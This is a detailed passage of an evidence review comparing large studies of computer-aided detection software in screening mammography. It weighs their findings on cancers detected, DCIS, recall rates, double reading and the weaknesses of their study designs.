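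Their 2011 study was much larger. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), it covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 clinics in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five clinics adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that 1,013 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. That is more than six times as many as in the 2007 study. The seven states include the three from the earlier study, and the years overlap, so both studies probably include many of the same mammograms. The 2011 study is therefore better treated as an enlarged version of the first than as an independent repeat.

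*Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection*, a 2013 study by Fenton's group, used Medicare and cancer registry data on 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, who had 409,459 screening mammograms between 2001 and 2006. Medicare's records show which further tests a woman had, but not how suspicious the radiologist thought her mammogram looked.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, again used the consortium's records, but only for digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. At 66 clinics, 271 radiologists had read 495,818 of these mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The study mostly compared clinics and radiologists that used CAD with those that didn't, whereas Gur's group and Fenton's first two studies mainly compared results before and after clinics installed it.

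None of the five studies was randomized, so the women or clinics with CAD may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Fenton's and Lehman's groups adjusted for the differences they could measure, such as age and the time since a woman's last mammogram. None of the studies measured deaths from breast cancer.

### Cancers found

The table gives rates per 1,000 mammograms, first without CAD and then with it. The 2007 row covers only the seven clinics that installed the software. The 2011 study's cancer figures come from Yee (2011), *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, and its recall figures come from NEJM Clinician.

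| Study | All cancers found | Invasive cancers | DCIS | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | 3.49 / 3.55 | (not given) | (not given) | 113.9 / 114.0 |
| Fenton, 2007 | 4.15 / 4.20 | 2.98 / 2.63 | 1.17 / 1.57 | 101 / 132 |
| Fenton, 2011 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 84 / 89 |
| Lehman, 2015 | 4.10 / 4.06 | 3.05 / 2.91 | 0.95 / 1.19 | 91 / 87 |

In all three studies that count invasive cancers separately, radiologists found fewer of them with CAD than without it. This does not show that CAD made them miss cancers. The 12% fall in the 2007 study could easily be chance. The fall in the 2011 study is too large for chance, but it disappeared when Fenton's team adjusted for other differences, including the year and the women's use of hormone therapy. The adjusted odds ratio for finding any cancer was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The women screened in the later years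 probably had less cancer. Many American women stopped taking hormone therapy after 2002, when a large trial linked it to breast cancer.

The 2015 study is the most informative about how large the benefit of CAD could be. After adjustment, Lehman and colleagues estimated the odds of finding a cancer with CAD at 0.99 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.15. Freer and Ulissey's gain of 19.5% lies outside that range. For invasive cancers alone, the upper end of the interval is a gain of about 8%. Gur's results are compatible with a slightly larger benefit, with an interval from 11% fewer cancers to 19% more. These findings are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the one manufacturers had advertised.

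In the 2007 study, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0% with CAD, but the change was not statistically significant. Part of the rise reflects a change in the mix of cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists detected about 78% of invasive cancers before CAD and 80% after, and about 88% of DCIS before and 92% after. Because DCIS made up a larger share of the cancers after the clinics installed CAD, overall sensitivity rose more than sensitivity to invasive cancer. MDedge reports that the odds ratio for sensitivity in the 2011 study was 1.06 for all cancers and 0.96 for invasive ones, and that neither differed significantly from 1. Lehman's group found a sensitivity of 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and this difference was not significant either.

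### More DCIS, and possibly earlier cancers

CAD was associated with more findings of DCIS. The DCIS detection rate was higher with CAD in all three studies that reported one, significantly so in Lehman's, and Fenton's 2013 study of Medicare women also found more DCIS. In the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers that radiologists detected. The simplest explanation is that the software was best at marking calcifications.

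It is uncertain whether finding more DCIS helped anyone. Some DCIS would have become invasive, and finding it early may spare a woman worse treatment later. But Fenton's group warned in 2013 that many cases may never have caused harm, "particularly in an older population" (quoted in The ASCO Post). The National Cancer Institute cites the radiologist Ferris Hall, who wrote in an editorial on the 2007 study that finding DCIS accounts for only about 10% of the deaths that screening prevents. If so, even a large rise in DCIS findings would prevent few additional deaths.

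These studies can't measure how much DCIS radiologists would have missed without CAD. DCIS rarely causes symptoms within a year, so missed cases seldom enter the statistics. Lehman's group found high sensitivity for DCIS both with CAD (93.2%) and without it (94.3%), although the detection rates differed by a quarter. Extra DCIS findings increase both the number of cancers detected and the number known to exist, so sensitivity hardly changes.

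Even if CAD didn't increase the number of invasive cancers found, it might help radiologists find them sooner, when tumours are smaller and have spread less. Fenton's 2011 study found no sign of this. Yee reports that 60% of invasive cancers were at stage 1 before CAD and 58% after, and that the average tumour measured 18.6 millimetres before and 19.4 after. The proportion of women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes was 73% before and 74% after.

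The 2013 study was more favorable to CAD. Fierce Healthcare's *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer detection at cost of more false positives* reports that CAD increased detection of both early-stage invasive cancer and DCIS. *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, a later paper on how long radiologists spend on CAD marks, presents the two results together and notes that overlapping groups of researchers produced them.

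This is the best evidence in the five studies that CAD may have helped patients with invasive cancer. But women whose clinics had CAD may also have gone for screening more often, and frequent screening finds cancers earlier with or without CAD. In Lehman's data, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came about a year after the woman's previous one, compared with 57.5% of those read without it. If Medicare's patients differed in the same way, adjustment may have removed only part of the effect. The 2011 comparison was less vulnerable to this problem because it compared clinics that adopted CAD with their own earlier results.

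### Women recalled for nothing

Fenton's 2007 study is the source of the most alarming figures about false alarms. These are the results for the seven clinics before and after they installed CAD, next to the 36 clinics that never did:

| | Seven clinics before CAD | Seven clinics after CAD | 36 clinics without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
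| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |

All the changes at the seven clinics were statistically significant. Recalls rose by about 31% and biopsies by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed.

Before they adopted CAD, the seven clinics recalled fewer women than the other 36. Groups that start out unusually low often move back towards the average, and Fenton's team considered whether that had happened here. They pointed out that the seven clinics ended up recalling more women than the rest. A return to the average could explain a rise in the recall rate from 10.1% to about 11.2%, but not the further rise to 13.2%.

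Women recalled because of a false alarm can remain more worried about breast cancer for years, according to research by Noel Brewer of the University of North Carolina, cited by the National Cancer Institute. Stephen Taplin, who worked on the 2007 study, was also concerned that a biopsy might distort the breast tissue and make later mammograms harder to read.

Recalls rose much less in the 2011 study, from 8.4% to 8.9%, while specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, according to NEJM Clinician. That is five more recalls per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 31 in the 2007 study. The adjusted odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, which would lower a specificity of 91.9% to about 90.8%, so the real effect may have been closer to 11 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

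Fenton's 2013 study also found more false positives with CAD. According to The ASCO Post, his team concluded that CAD probably accounted for "a substantial fraction" of follow-up imaging and biopsies among Medicare patients.

Gur's group found that recall rates before and after CAD were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, the recall rate fell from 11.62% to 11.05%, but the change was not significant. Lehman's group found no significant difference in recall rate (8.7% with CAD, 9.1% without) or specificity (91.6% with CAD, 91.4% without).

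Taylor and Potts (2008) combined results from many smaller studies in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*. Their full paper, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, covers ten studies of CAD and seventeen of double reading, each compared with a single unaided reader. CAD increased recalls but did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. Double reading found more cancers, and it also reduced recalls when clinics used arbitration to settle disagreements between the two readers. Taylor and Potts therefore saw strong grounds for preferring a second human reader to CAD.

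The review also cautions that the effect on recalls varied considerably across its ten studies. A clinic therefore can't tell from the average what to expect. The studies also predate Fenton's 2011 work and Lehman's, so the average is of little use for judging CAD on digital images.

### How many recalls for each extra cancer?

Fenton's team estimated in 2007 that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for every additional cancer found. The National Institutes of Health press release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives the same estimates as 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies, because it leaves out the one woman who did have cancer.

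The study's main results give a very different figure. Recalls rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000, and cancers found rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. That is 31 extra recalls for 0.05 extra cancers, or 620 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

Fenton's team put their working in an appendix to the paper. Two assumptions reproduce both of their estimates from the published results, so this is very likely what they did. One is that cancer was equally common among women screened with and without CAD, at the rate for the whole study, which was 2,351 cancers in 429,345 mammograms or 5.48 per 1,000. The other is that the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% was a real effect of the software. The calculation is then:

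- extra cancers found per 1,000 = 5.48 × (0.840 − 0.804) = 0.197
- recalls per extra cancer = 31 ÷ 0.197 = 157
- biopsies per extra cancer = 2.9 ÷ 0.197 = 15

The raw rates give a higher figure because cancer happened to be slightly rarer after the seven clinics installed CAD, falling from 5.16 to 5.00 per 1,000 women screened. The radiologists detected a larger share of the cancers present, but there were fewer to detect, so the detection rate hardly changed.

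Holding the cancer rate constant is the better method, because software cannot change how many women arrive with cancer. The raw figure is also unstable, because it divides by the number of extra cancers found with CAD. The difference of 0.05 per 1,000 amounts to between one and two cancers among the 31,186 mammograms read with CAD, so finding two fewer would have eliminated it.

But the estimate of 157 recalls per extra cancer isn't much more reliable. It depends on a gain in sensitivity that amounts to about six cancers and was not statistically significant. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 10. With the largest gain, the figure would be roughly 54. With a loss, there would be more recalls and fewer cancers detected. The estimate also counts DCIS as cancer. For invasive cancers alone, sensitivity rose by about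 two points, and the same calculation gives around 360 recalls per extra cancer.

Other studies lead to wildly different ratios:

| Basis | Extra recalls per 1,000 | Extra cancers per 1,000 | Recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | 0.1 | 0.06 | about 2 |
| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | 12 | 0.6 | 19 |
| ECRI Institute review | 11 to 13 | 0.5 | 22 to 26 |
| Fenton, 2007, constant cancer rate | 31 | 0.2 | 157 |
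| Fenton, 2007, raw rates | 31 | 0.05 | 620 |
| Fenton, 2011, raw rates | 5 | −0.4 | none |
| Lehman, 2015 | −4 | −0.04 | none |

Spokane Journal of Business' *Software for mammography could help find more cancer* reports estimates from the ECRI Institute, a non-profit organisation that assesses medical technology. ECRI estimated that CAD finds 50 additional cancers for every 100,000 women screened and causes between 1,090 and 1,290 additional false recalls per 100,000 healthy women. That is about two and a half times as many extra cancers as Fenton estimated, with well under half the extra recalls, so the ratio of extra cancers to extra recalls is more than six times as high.

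Both numbers in Gur's ratio of two extra recalls per extra cancer are close to zero, so the ratio doesn't show that CAD worked very well in that practice. When the number of extra cancers is this small and uncertain, the ratio can take almost any value, and it is more informative to report the extra recalls and extra cancers separately. If one ratio from the 2007 study has to be quoted, 157 is more defensible than 620, and it is still over six times the 24 needless recalls per cancer in the earlier example of ordinary reading.

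Fenton's team also estimated that universal use of CAD would cost the United States $550 million a year in software fees and follow-up of the extra recalls. This would increase the national cost of screening mammography by about 18%. The follow-up part of the estimate assumes that recalls everywhere would rise as they had at the seven clinics, which the later studies make doubtful.

### Why did recalls rise in some studies only?

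Film is one possible reason. Fenton's 2011 study covered only film mammograms, and MDedge quotes his team's warning that scanning film "may introduce noise and adversely affect performance". Noise could produce more false marks. But the same researchers noted that small studies had found CAD to perform similarly on film and digital images. Gur's study also dates from the years when most clinics used film, and it found no rise in recalls.

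Experience with CAD is another possible explanation. Radiologists who are new to the software may take its marks too seriously and later learn to dismiss the false ones. Two studies found evidence against this. When Fenton's team repeated their 2007 analysis without each clinic's first three months of CAD, the loss of specificity was slightly larger. They also found no sign that the loss faded over the study period. Lehman's group left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change. If radiologists did learn to ignore false marks, it must have taken longer than these checks could detect.

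R2 also updated its software after 2002, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR Statement on NEJM Study Regarding CAD in Mammography* (2007) suggested that newer versions might perform better. The rise in recalls was largest in the study with the oldest software, smaller in the study that ran to 2006, and absent in the study of digital mammography that ran to 2009. Better software could explain this pattern, but so could a gradual change in how radiologists treated the marks.

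The design of the comparison probably matters at least as much. In a before-and-after study, the effects of anything else that changed over the same years can be mistaken for effects of CAD. Fenton's main 2007 analysis adjusted for the women, the radiologists and the clinics, but not for the calendar year. Data from the 36 clinics without CAD could have shown whether recalls were rising everywhere, but the published table gives only one recall rate for them over the whole period. The 2011 study did adjust for the year, and it found a much smaller effect of CAD on recalls.

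A side-by-side comparison of clinics with and without CAD can understate a real increase in recalls. If researchers had looked at the clinics in the 2007 study only after CAD arrived, they would have compared a recall rate of 13.2% at the seven clinics that bought it with 11.2% at the other 36, and concluded that CAD added 2 percentage points. But the rate at the seven clinics had risen by 3.1 points. The side-by-side comparison would have missed about a third of that increase because those clinics started out with a lower recall rate than the others.

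The 2015 study might have had the same problem, but Lehman's group could partly check for it. Of their 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at several sites. A radiologist who tends to recall few women presumably does so at every site, so comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes the differences between radiologists. The specificity of these 107 was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it, which gives no sign that CAD added false alarms.

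The number of clinics also matters more than the number of mammograms. The 31,186 CAD mammograms in Fenton's 2007 study came from only seven clinics with 38 radiologists between them, so a change of habits at one or two busy clinics could have shifted the overall recall rate substantially. This was less of a risk in the 2011 study, which had 25 clinics.

The 2011 result is therefore probably a better guide than the 2007 one to what happened when film clinics installed CAD: recalls rose by roughly half to one percentage point. By the digital period the increase seems to have disappeared, possibly because radiologists had come to disregard nearly all the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment with digital mammograms in which the marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. If readers ignore the marks, CAD leads to neither extra recalls nor extra cancer detections.

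### Did CAD make radiologists less accurate?

In 2007, Fenton's team concluded that CAD reduced accuracy, because the AUC was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

The drop in AUC is large and hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The average of sensitivity and specificity, a simple substitute for the AUC when readers only answer yes or no, was 0.853 at the seven clinics before CAD and 0.856 after, so accuracy by that measure barely changed. The radiologists recalled more women, which slightly raised sensitivity and slightly lowered specificity, as a lower threshold for recall normally does. The adjusted odds ratios, 1.46 for sensitivity and 0.68 for specificity, also cancel out almost exactly.

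The AUC came from a statistical model of all 43 clinics, based on how suspicious radiologists rated each mammogram. Much of the drop must therefore come from how they rated mammograms, or from differences between clinics, rather than from decisions about whether to recall a woman. The recall decision matters more for patients. The finding that CAD increased false alarms without clearly increasing the number of cancers detected is better supported than the claim that it made radiologists worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

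Lehman's group found a similar result using a different method. They calculated the area under only the part of the curve that covers the false-positive rates seen in practice, which was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without. The difference here came from missed cancers, as sensitivity among the 135 radiologists in this analysis was 84.9% with CAD and 89.3% without, while specificity was nearly the same.

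The gap was wider among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. They detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 0.53). If this result is right, CAD roughly halved the odds that the same radiologist would detect a given cancer, which could happen if readers look less carefully when the software marks nothing.

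The evidence that these radiologists missed a larger share of cancers with CAD is weaker than the size of the study suggests. They read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common among the women in the smaller group as among all women whose mammograms were read without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of about 14 cancers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97, just below the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

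The two groups also included different women, since the same radiologist read different mammograms at different sites. Lehman's group acknowledged that clinics may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms, and urged caution because the result came from a subgroup. The data give reason to suspect that CAD led radiologists to miss some cancers, but they are far from proving it.

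## Do the favourable studies overturn that result?

CAD's defenders responded to these results by pointing to large studies in which CAD had done well, and by arguing that studies like Fenton's could not have detected a benefit even if there was one.

The simplest test would assign women at random to one reader with CAD or one reader without it. None of the large studies did that. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in North Carolina who ran one of the favourable studies, thought such a trial would be "ethically difficult", according to Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. That objection assumes the benefit that the trial would measure. Researchers used other designs instead:

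| Design | What it compares | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | One reader's decisions on the same mammogram before and after seeing the marks | Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | The reader knows the marks are coming |
| Before and after | Clinics before and after they installed CAD | Fenton, 2007 and 2011 | Other things change over the same years |
| Side by side | Clinics or readers with and without CAD | Lehman, 2015 | The clinics and the women may differ |
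| Against two readers | One reader with CAD and two readers without it | CADET II, 2008 | Nobody reads alone without CAD |
| Reader study | Readings of a selected set of old mammograms, with and without marks | The British trial with 50 readers | Cancer is far too common in the set, and no patient depends on the result |

### CADET II: one reader with CAD against two readers

The British trial CADET II is the best evidence in CAD's favour. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres, in a ratio of 1:1:28, to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or by both methods. The groups had 1,152, 1,182 and 28,723 women respectively (Yee, 2008, *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*). The main comparison was therefore between the two methods on the same mammograms, using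 the 28,204 women in the third group with usable results.

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, report that both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. Of the other 57, the two readers found 29 and the reader with CAD found 28. The total therefore includes no cancers that both methods missed, and Gilbert's team acknowledged that this made their sensitivity figures too high.

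CADET II was an equivalence trial. An ordinary trial tests whether two methods differ, and if it finds no difference, it may have been too small to detect one. In an equivalence trial, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and they call the methods equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside that margin.

The interval in CADET II was fairly wide, from 7.4 percentage points worse with CAD to 6.6 points better. At the worse end, one reader with CAD would find about 8% fewer cancers than two readers. Gilbert's team cited estimates that a second reader increases detection by 4% to 14%, so one reader without CAD would find about 4% to 12% fewer cancers than two. The trial's best estimate is that one reader with CAD did as well as two, but its results are also compatible with CAD having added nothing.

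The trial did not include single reading without CAD, which would have settled whether the software helps a person who reads alone. To conclude that it does, one has to assume that the second reader was helping in these three centres. All the readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. If they were so good that a second reader added little, one of them could have matched two with or without the software.

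According to HealthDay, Gilbert's team said their results applied to programmes in which double reading is standard. For single-reading programmes, they claimed only that CAD had the "potential" to raise detection to the level of two readers. A commentator in NEJM Clinician thought the implications for American practice were unclear, partly because some of the British readers were not doctors.

The reader with CAD also recalled about 140 more women than the two readers did, while finding one fewer cancer. Arbitration probably explains part of the difference in recalls. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or another pair decided, and Gilbert recommended doing the same with CAD to keep recalls down. Guerriero and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with CAD saved £1,176 of reading time per 1,000 women. In a large unit, however, the extra recalls cost £764 and equipment,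 maintenance and training cost £639, so CAD was £227 more expensive overall.

### Gromet's study in Charlotte

In *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, Gromet (2008) reviewed 231,221 film mammograms from Charlotte Radiology, the practice where he led breast imaging. Two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when the practice switched to one radiologist with CAD. The same nine radiologists did the first readings before the switch and the CAD readings after it.

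| | First reader alone | Both readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 112,413 | 112,413 | 118,808 |
| Recall rate | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.20 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

Unlike CADET II, this study has a figure for one reader without CAD. With CAD, sensitivity was nine percentage points higher and four more women per 1,000 were recalled, which looks excellent for the software. Compared with two readers, one reader with CAD had a significantly lower recall rate. Azavedo and colleagues also list its higher sensitivity as significant, but Gromet reported that the difference in sensitivity was not significant.

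But the cancer detection rate was only 2% higher with CAD than for the first reader, a difference well within chance. Sensitivity rose much more because fewer cancers were known in the CAD period. The published rates imply about 5.07 known cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the double-reading years and 4.65 in the CAD years. The women screened in the CAD years may have had less cancer, or their mammograms may have had less follow-up. Azavedo and colleagues found the follow-up time unclear.

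Another reason is how the study counted missed cancers. In the double-reading years, the second reader found about 0.34 cancers per 1,000 that the first had missed, and each counted against the first reader. The CAD years had no second reader to find such cancers, and many would have gone undetected until the next screen. If none of the 0.34 per 1,000 had been found during follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity would have been 87%, and CAD's advantage would have been about three percentage points instead of nine. Knowing that a colleague would check the film may also have made the first reader less careful.

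CAD led to fewer recalls than double reading in Charlotte but more in England. The difference probably comes from what each practice did when its two readers disagreed. In Charlotte, the second reader raised the recall rate from 10.2% to 11.9%, so one reader's suspicion often seems to have been enough for a recall. In England, an arbiter could overrule that reader. In the review by Taylor and Potts, double reading with arbitration lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8%, while CAD raised them by 9% to 12%.

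Azavedo and colleagues, reviewing the evidence for a Swedish government agency, started with 1,049 abstracts and accepted only four studies that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. They rated CADET II as moderate in quality and the other three, including Gromet's, as low. In the two smaller studies, two readers found more cancers than one reader with CAD, but neither difference was statistically significant. In an American study of 6,381 examinations, the reader with CAD found 2.0 cancers per 1,000 and two readers found 2.4. In a British study of 6,111, the reader with CAD found 91.5% of the known cancers and two readers found 98.4%, and CAD led to significantly more recalls. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether one reader with CAD was as accurate as two. They also doubted that results from such experienced readers, using scanned film, would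 apply elsewhere.

### Would a real benefit have shown up?

The most serious objection to Fenton's studies came from Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago. Nishikawa, Giger and colleagues (2011) responded to Fenton's 2011 study in a letter to the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, which printed it the following January with a reply from Fenton's group. Nishikawa also argued in a 2011 talk in Berlin that before-and-after studies cannot measure CAD's benefit by counting cancers. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports the argument in detail.

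Suppose that 100 new cancers become detectable each year, that radiologists miss 20% of them without CAD and 10% with it, and that they find every missed cancer at the next annual screen.

| | New cancers | Left over from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

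After CAD is introduced, the number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to its earlier level. If *N* cancers become detectable each year and radiologists miss a share *q* of them until the next year, they find (1 − *q*)*N* + *qN* = *N* in a settled year, whatever the value of *q*. If *N* is 100 and *q* is 10%, CAD lets radiologists find ten cancers each year that they would otherwise have found a year later. A matched study would still show this gain in later years, because the reader would find 90 cancers before seeing the marks and 100 after. So Freer and Ulissey's gain and Lehman's lack of one could in principle both be right.

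Nishikawa had a financial interest in CAD through shares in Hologic and royalties and research funds from the company. But the arithmetic is sound, and it weakens the evidence from detection rates. If CAD increases detection by 10% in the first year and not at all in later years, the average gain would be about 7% over the 18 months of CAD use in the 2007 study and 4% over the 28 months in the 2011 study. Neither study had enough cancers to reliably detect a change that small.

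The argument assumes that every missed cancer is found at the next screen. If half of them cause symptoms first, radiologists would find 90 cancers a year before CAD and 95 a year once the detection rate settles after CAD is introduced. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one, would fall from ten a year to five. A useful CAD system should therefore reduce interval cancers even after the detection rate has settled.

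The evidence is mixed on whether CAD reduces the number of cancers missed at screening and diagnosed within a year. The published rates in the 2007 study imply that these cancers fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 mammograms, a trend that Andy Smith of Hologic cited in CAD's defence in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007). The difference is about six cancers, the same six that produced the study's non-significant rise in sensitivity. In Lehman's much larger study, the rate was slightly higher with CAD, at about 0.7 per 1,000 compared with 0.6 without it. If CAD helped in that study, it helped with cancers that would not have surfaced for more than a year.

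Levman's *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2013) makes a related objection to comparisons of sensitivity. If a centre finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram, its measured sensitivity is 80%. If CAD then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited for a later screen, measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But those 100 cancers were also there before CAD, and nobody counted them as missed. Counting them would have given an earlier sensitivity of 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, so a real gain of nine points appears as a gain of less than two.

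This bias is real and affects Fenton's first two studies. However, it cannot explain why the 2011 study found lower sensitivity with CAD than in clinics that never used it, as Levman suggests it may. Extra cancers found with CAD add equally to the numerator and denominator of sensitivity, which always raises the fraction, so the bias can hide almost all of a gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

Nishikawa recommended that before-and-after studies look at the size and stage of tumours instead. Fenton's group had done so, and their results conflict. They found no improvement in 2011, but more early-stage invasive cancers among Medicare patients in 2013.

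### How far to trust matched studies

Nishikawa wanted to judge CAD by matched studies alone. *Meta-Analysis of Computer-aided Detection in Screening Mammography and Independent Double Reading* (Chang, Nishikawa and Pesce, 2008) combined seven such studies, with 55,937 women. CAD raised the odds of finding a cancer by 10% (95% confidence interval 6% to 15%) and the odds of recall by 13% (12% to 14%). Nishikawa's 2011 figures were similar, with 9.3% more cancers and 12.4% more recalls, and the positive predictive value fell from 5.0% to 4.9%. Many patients and doctors would accept those 2011 figures, which amount to about 27 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with 20 recalls per cancer in ordinary reading.

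The first reading is the weak point, as it was in Freer and Ulissey's study. Nishikawa conceded that busy radiologists might do only "a cursory read" before looking at the marks. A little of this could create the whole effect. If radiologists miss, on the first reading, one in twelve of the cancers they would have found without CAD, and the marks only recover those, a matched study will show a gain of 9%. Nishikawa said that the published studies do not show whether this bias, or the opposite one from readers trying harder, affected the results. Nishikawa also praised Gilbert's team for withholding the marks in a small fraction of cases so that readers could not rely on them.

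Matched studies also cannot easily show a loss, so their agreement is weaker evidence for CAD than it seems. Levman cites eleven matched studies and seven unmatched ones. A simple count therefore favours CAD, but the eleven matched studies share this weakness, and more studies of the same kind would not remove it.

Two radiologists debated the value of CAD in the journal *Radiology* in 2009, and the blog post *CAD and Screening Mammography* (2009) summarises their articles. Robyn Birdwell, whose analysis of missed cancers appeared earlier, argued that the preponderance of evidence supported CAD. She stressed that software does not get tired or distracted and can direct radiologists to spots they have overlooked. However, a tired radiologist still has to judge the marks. Liane Philpotts asked whether CAD could be detrimental. She pointed to its many false marks and the cancers it leaves unmarked,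 and said that deciding whom to recall is sometimes more an art than a science. She still wanted radiologists to use CAD, but cautiously and with an understanding of its limits.

### Were the readers too new and the software too old?

Several critics thought that the 2007 study had tested CAD under unfavourable conditions. It included few women with cancer, and its radiologists had read an average of 821 mammograms each with CAD, compared with 13,201 in Gromet's study. The small number of cancers can't explain the rise in recalls, because recalls involved far more women. Fenton responded to the concern about inexperience by saying that an 18-month learning curve "is important in its own right", since patients are screened during that time.

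Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, objected that women at the clinics without CAD were older and had denser breasts. That difference affects comparisons between clinics more than it affects the before-and-after figures for the seven clinics that installed CAD.

A before-and-after comparison of clinics also can't show how radiologists used the software on each mammogram. Some may have ignored the marks, or looked at them before reading the image. If so, the studies measured the effect of installing CAD rather than of using it as the label directed. Ignoring the marks would reduce any measured benefit or harm. Clinics and insurers were deciding whether to install and pay for CAD as radiologists used it in practice, so the effect of installing it was the right measure for them.

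The complaint about old software came up again in 2011, when the radiologist Michael Linver called the data from 1998 to 2006 out of date and found it hard to believe that current CAD did not help the average radiologist (Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*). Manufacturers can always make this argument, because the software changes during the years researchers need to collect enough cancer cases and follow the women.

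*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes how Elodia Cole of the Medical University of South Carolina and colleagues tested newer products on digital images. Fourteen radiologists read 300 mammograms with iCAD's SecondLook, and another 15 read a different 300 with Hologic's ImageChecker Cenova. Half the women in each set had cancer. The readers rated every case first without the software's marks and then with them.

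| | iCAD, without / with marks | ImageChecker, without / with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 49% / 51% | 51% / 53% |
| Specificity | 89% / 87% | 87% / 86% |
| AUC | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the readers left their rating unchanged in about 98% of cases. iCAD's software marked 75% of the cancers on its own, while the average reader recalled 49% unaided. Of every 100 cancers, the software therefore marked at least 26 that the average reader had missed, yet the marks led to only about two more correct recalls. So *a* in the earlier formula, the share of correct marks on missed cancers that readers acted on, was about 8% at most.

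Four readers in each group did improve significantly in both sensitivity and AUC. That is more than one would expect by chance, so CAD may help some individuals. Cole's team could not predict which readers would improve, since improvement was unrelated to experience with mammography.

An older reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave a very different result. In it, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%, and all 19 recalled more women. These radiologists responded to the marks and had more detections and more false alarms, while Cole's readers mostly did not respond and had no increase in either.

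### Which claims survive

The evidence that computer-aided detection does large harm is weak. The rise of three percentage points in recalls came from seven clinics, and Fenton's own larger study found a much smaller rise.

The best-supported finding about CAD is a small increase in recalls on film mammograms, because studies with different weaknesses found it. Recalls rose by about 12% in the matched studies, by 4% compared with the first reader in Charlotte, and by 6% before adjustment in Fenton's 2011 study. Gur's practice was an exception. On digital mammograms, neither Lehman's nor Cole's group found a clear increase.

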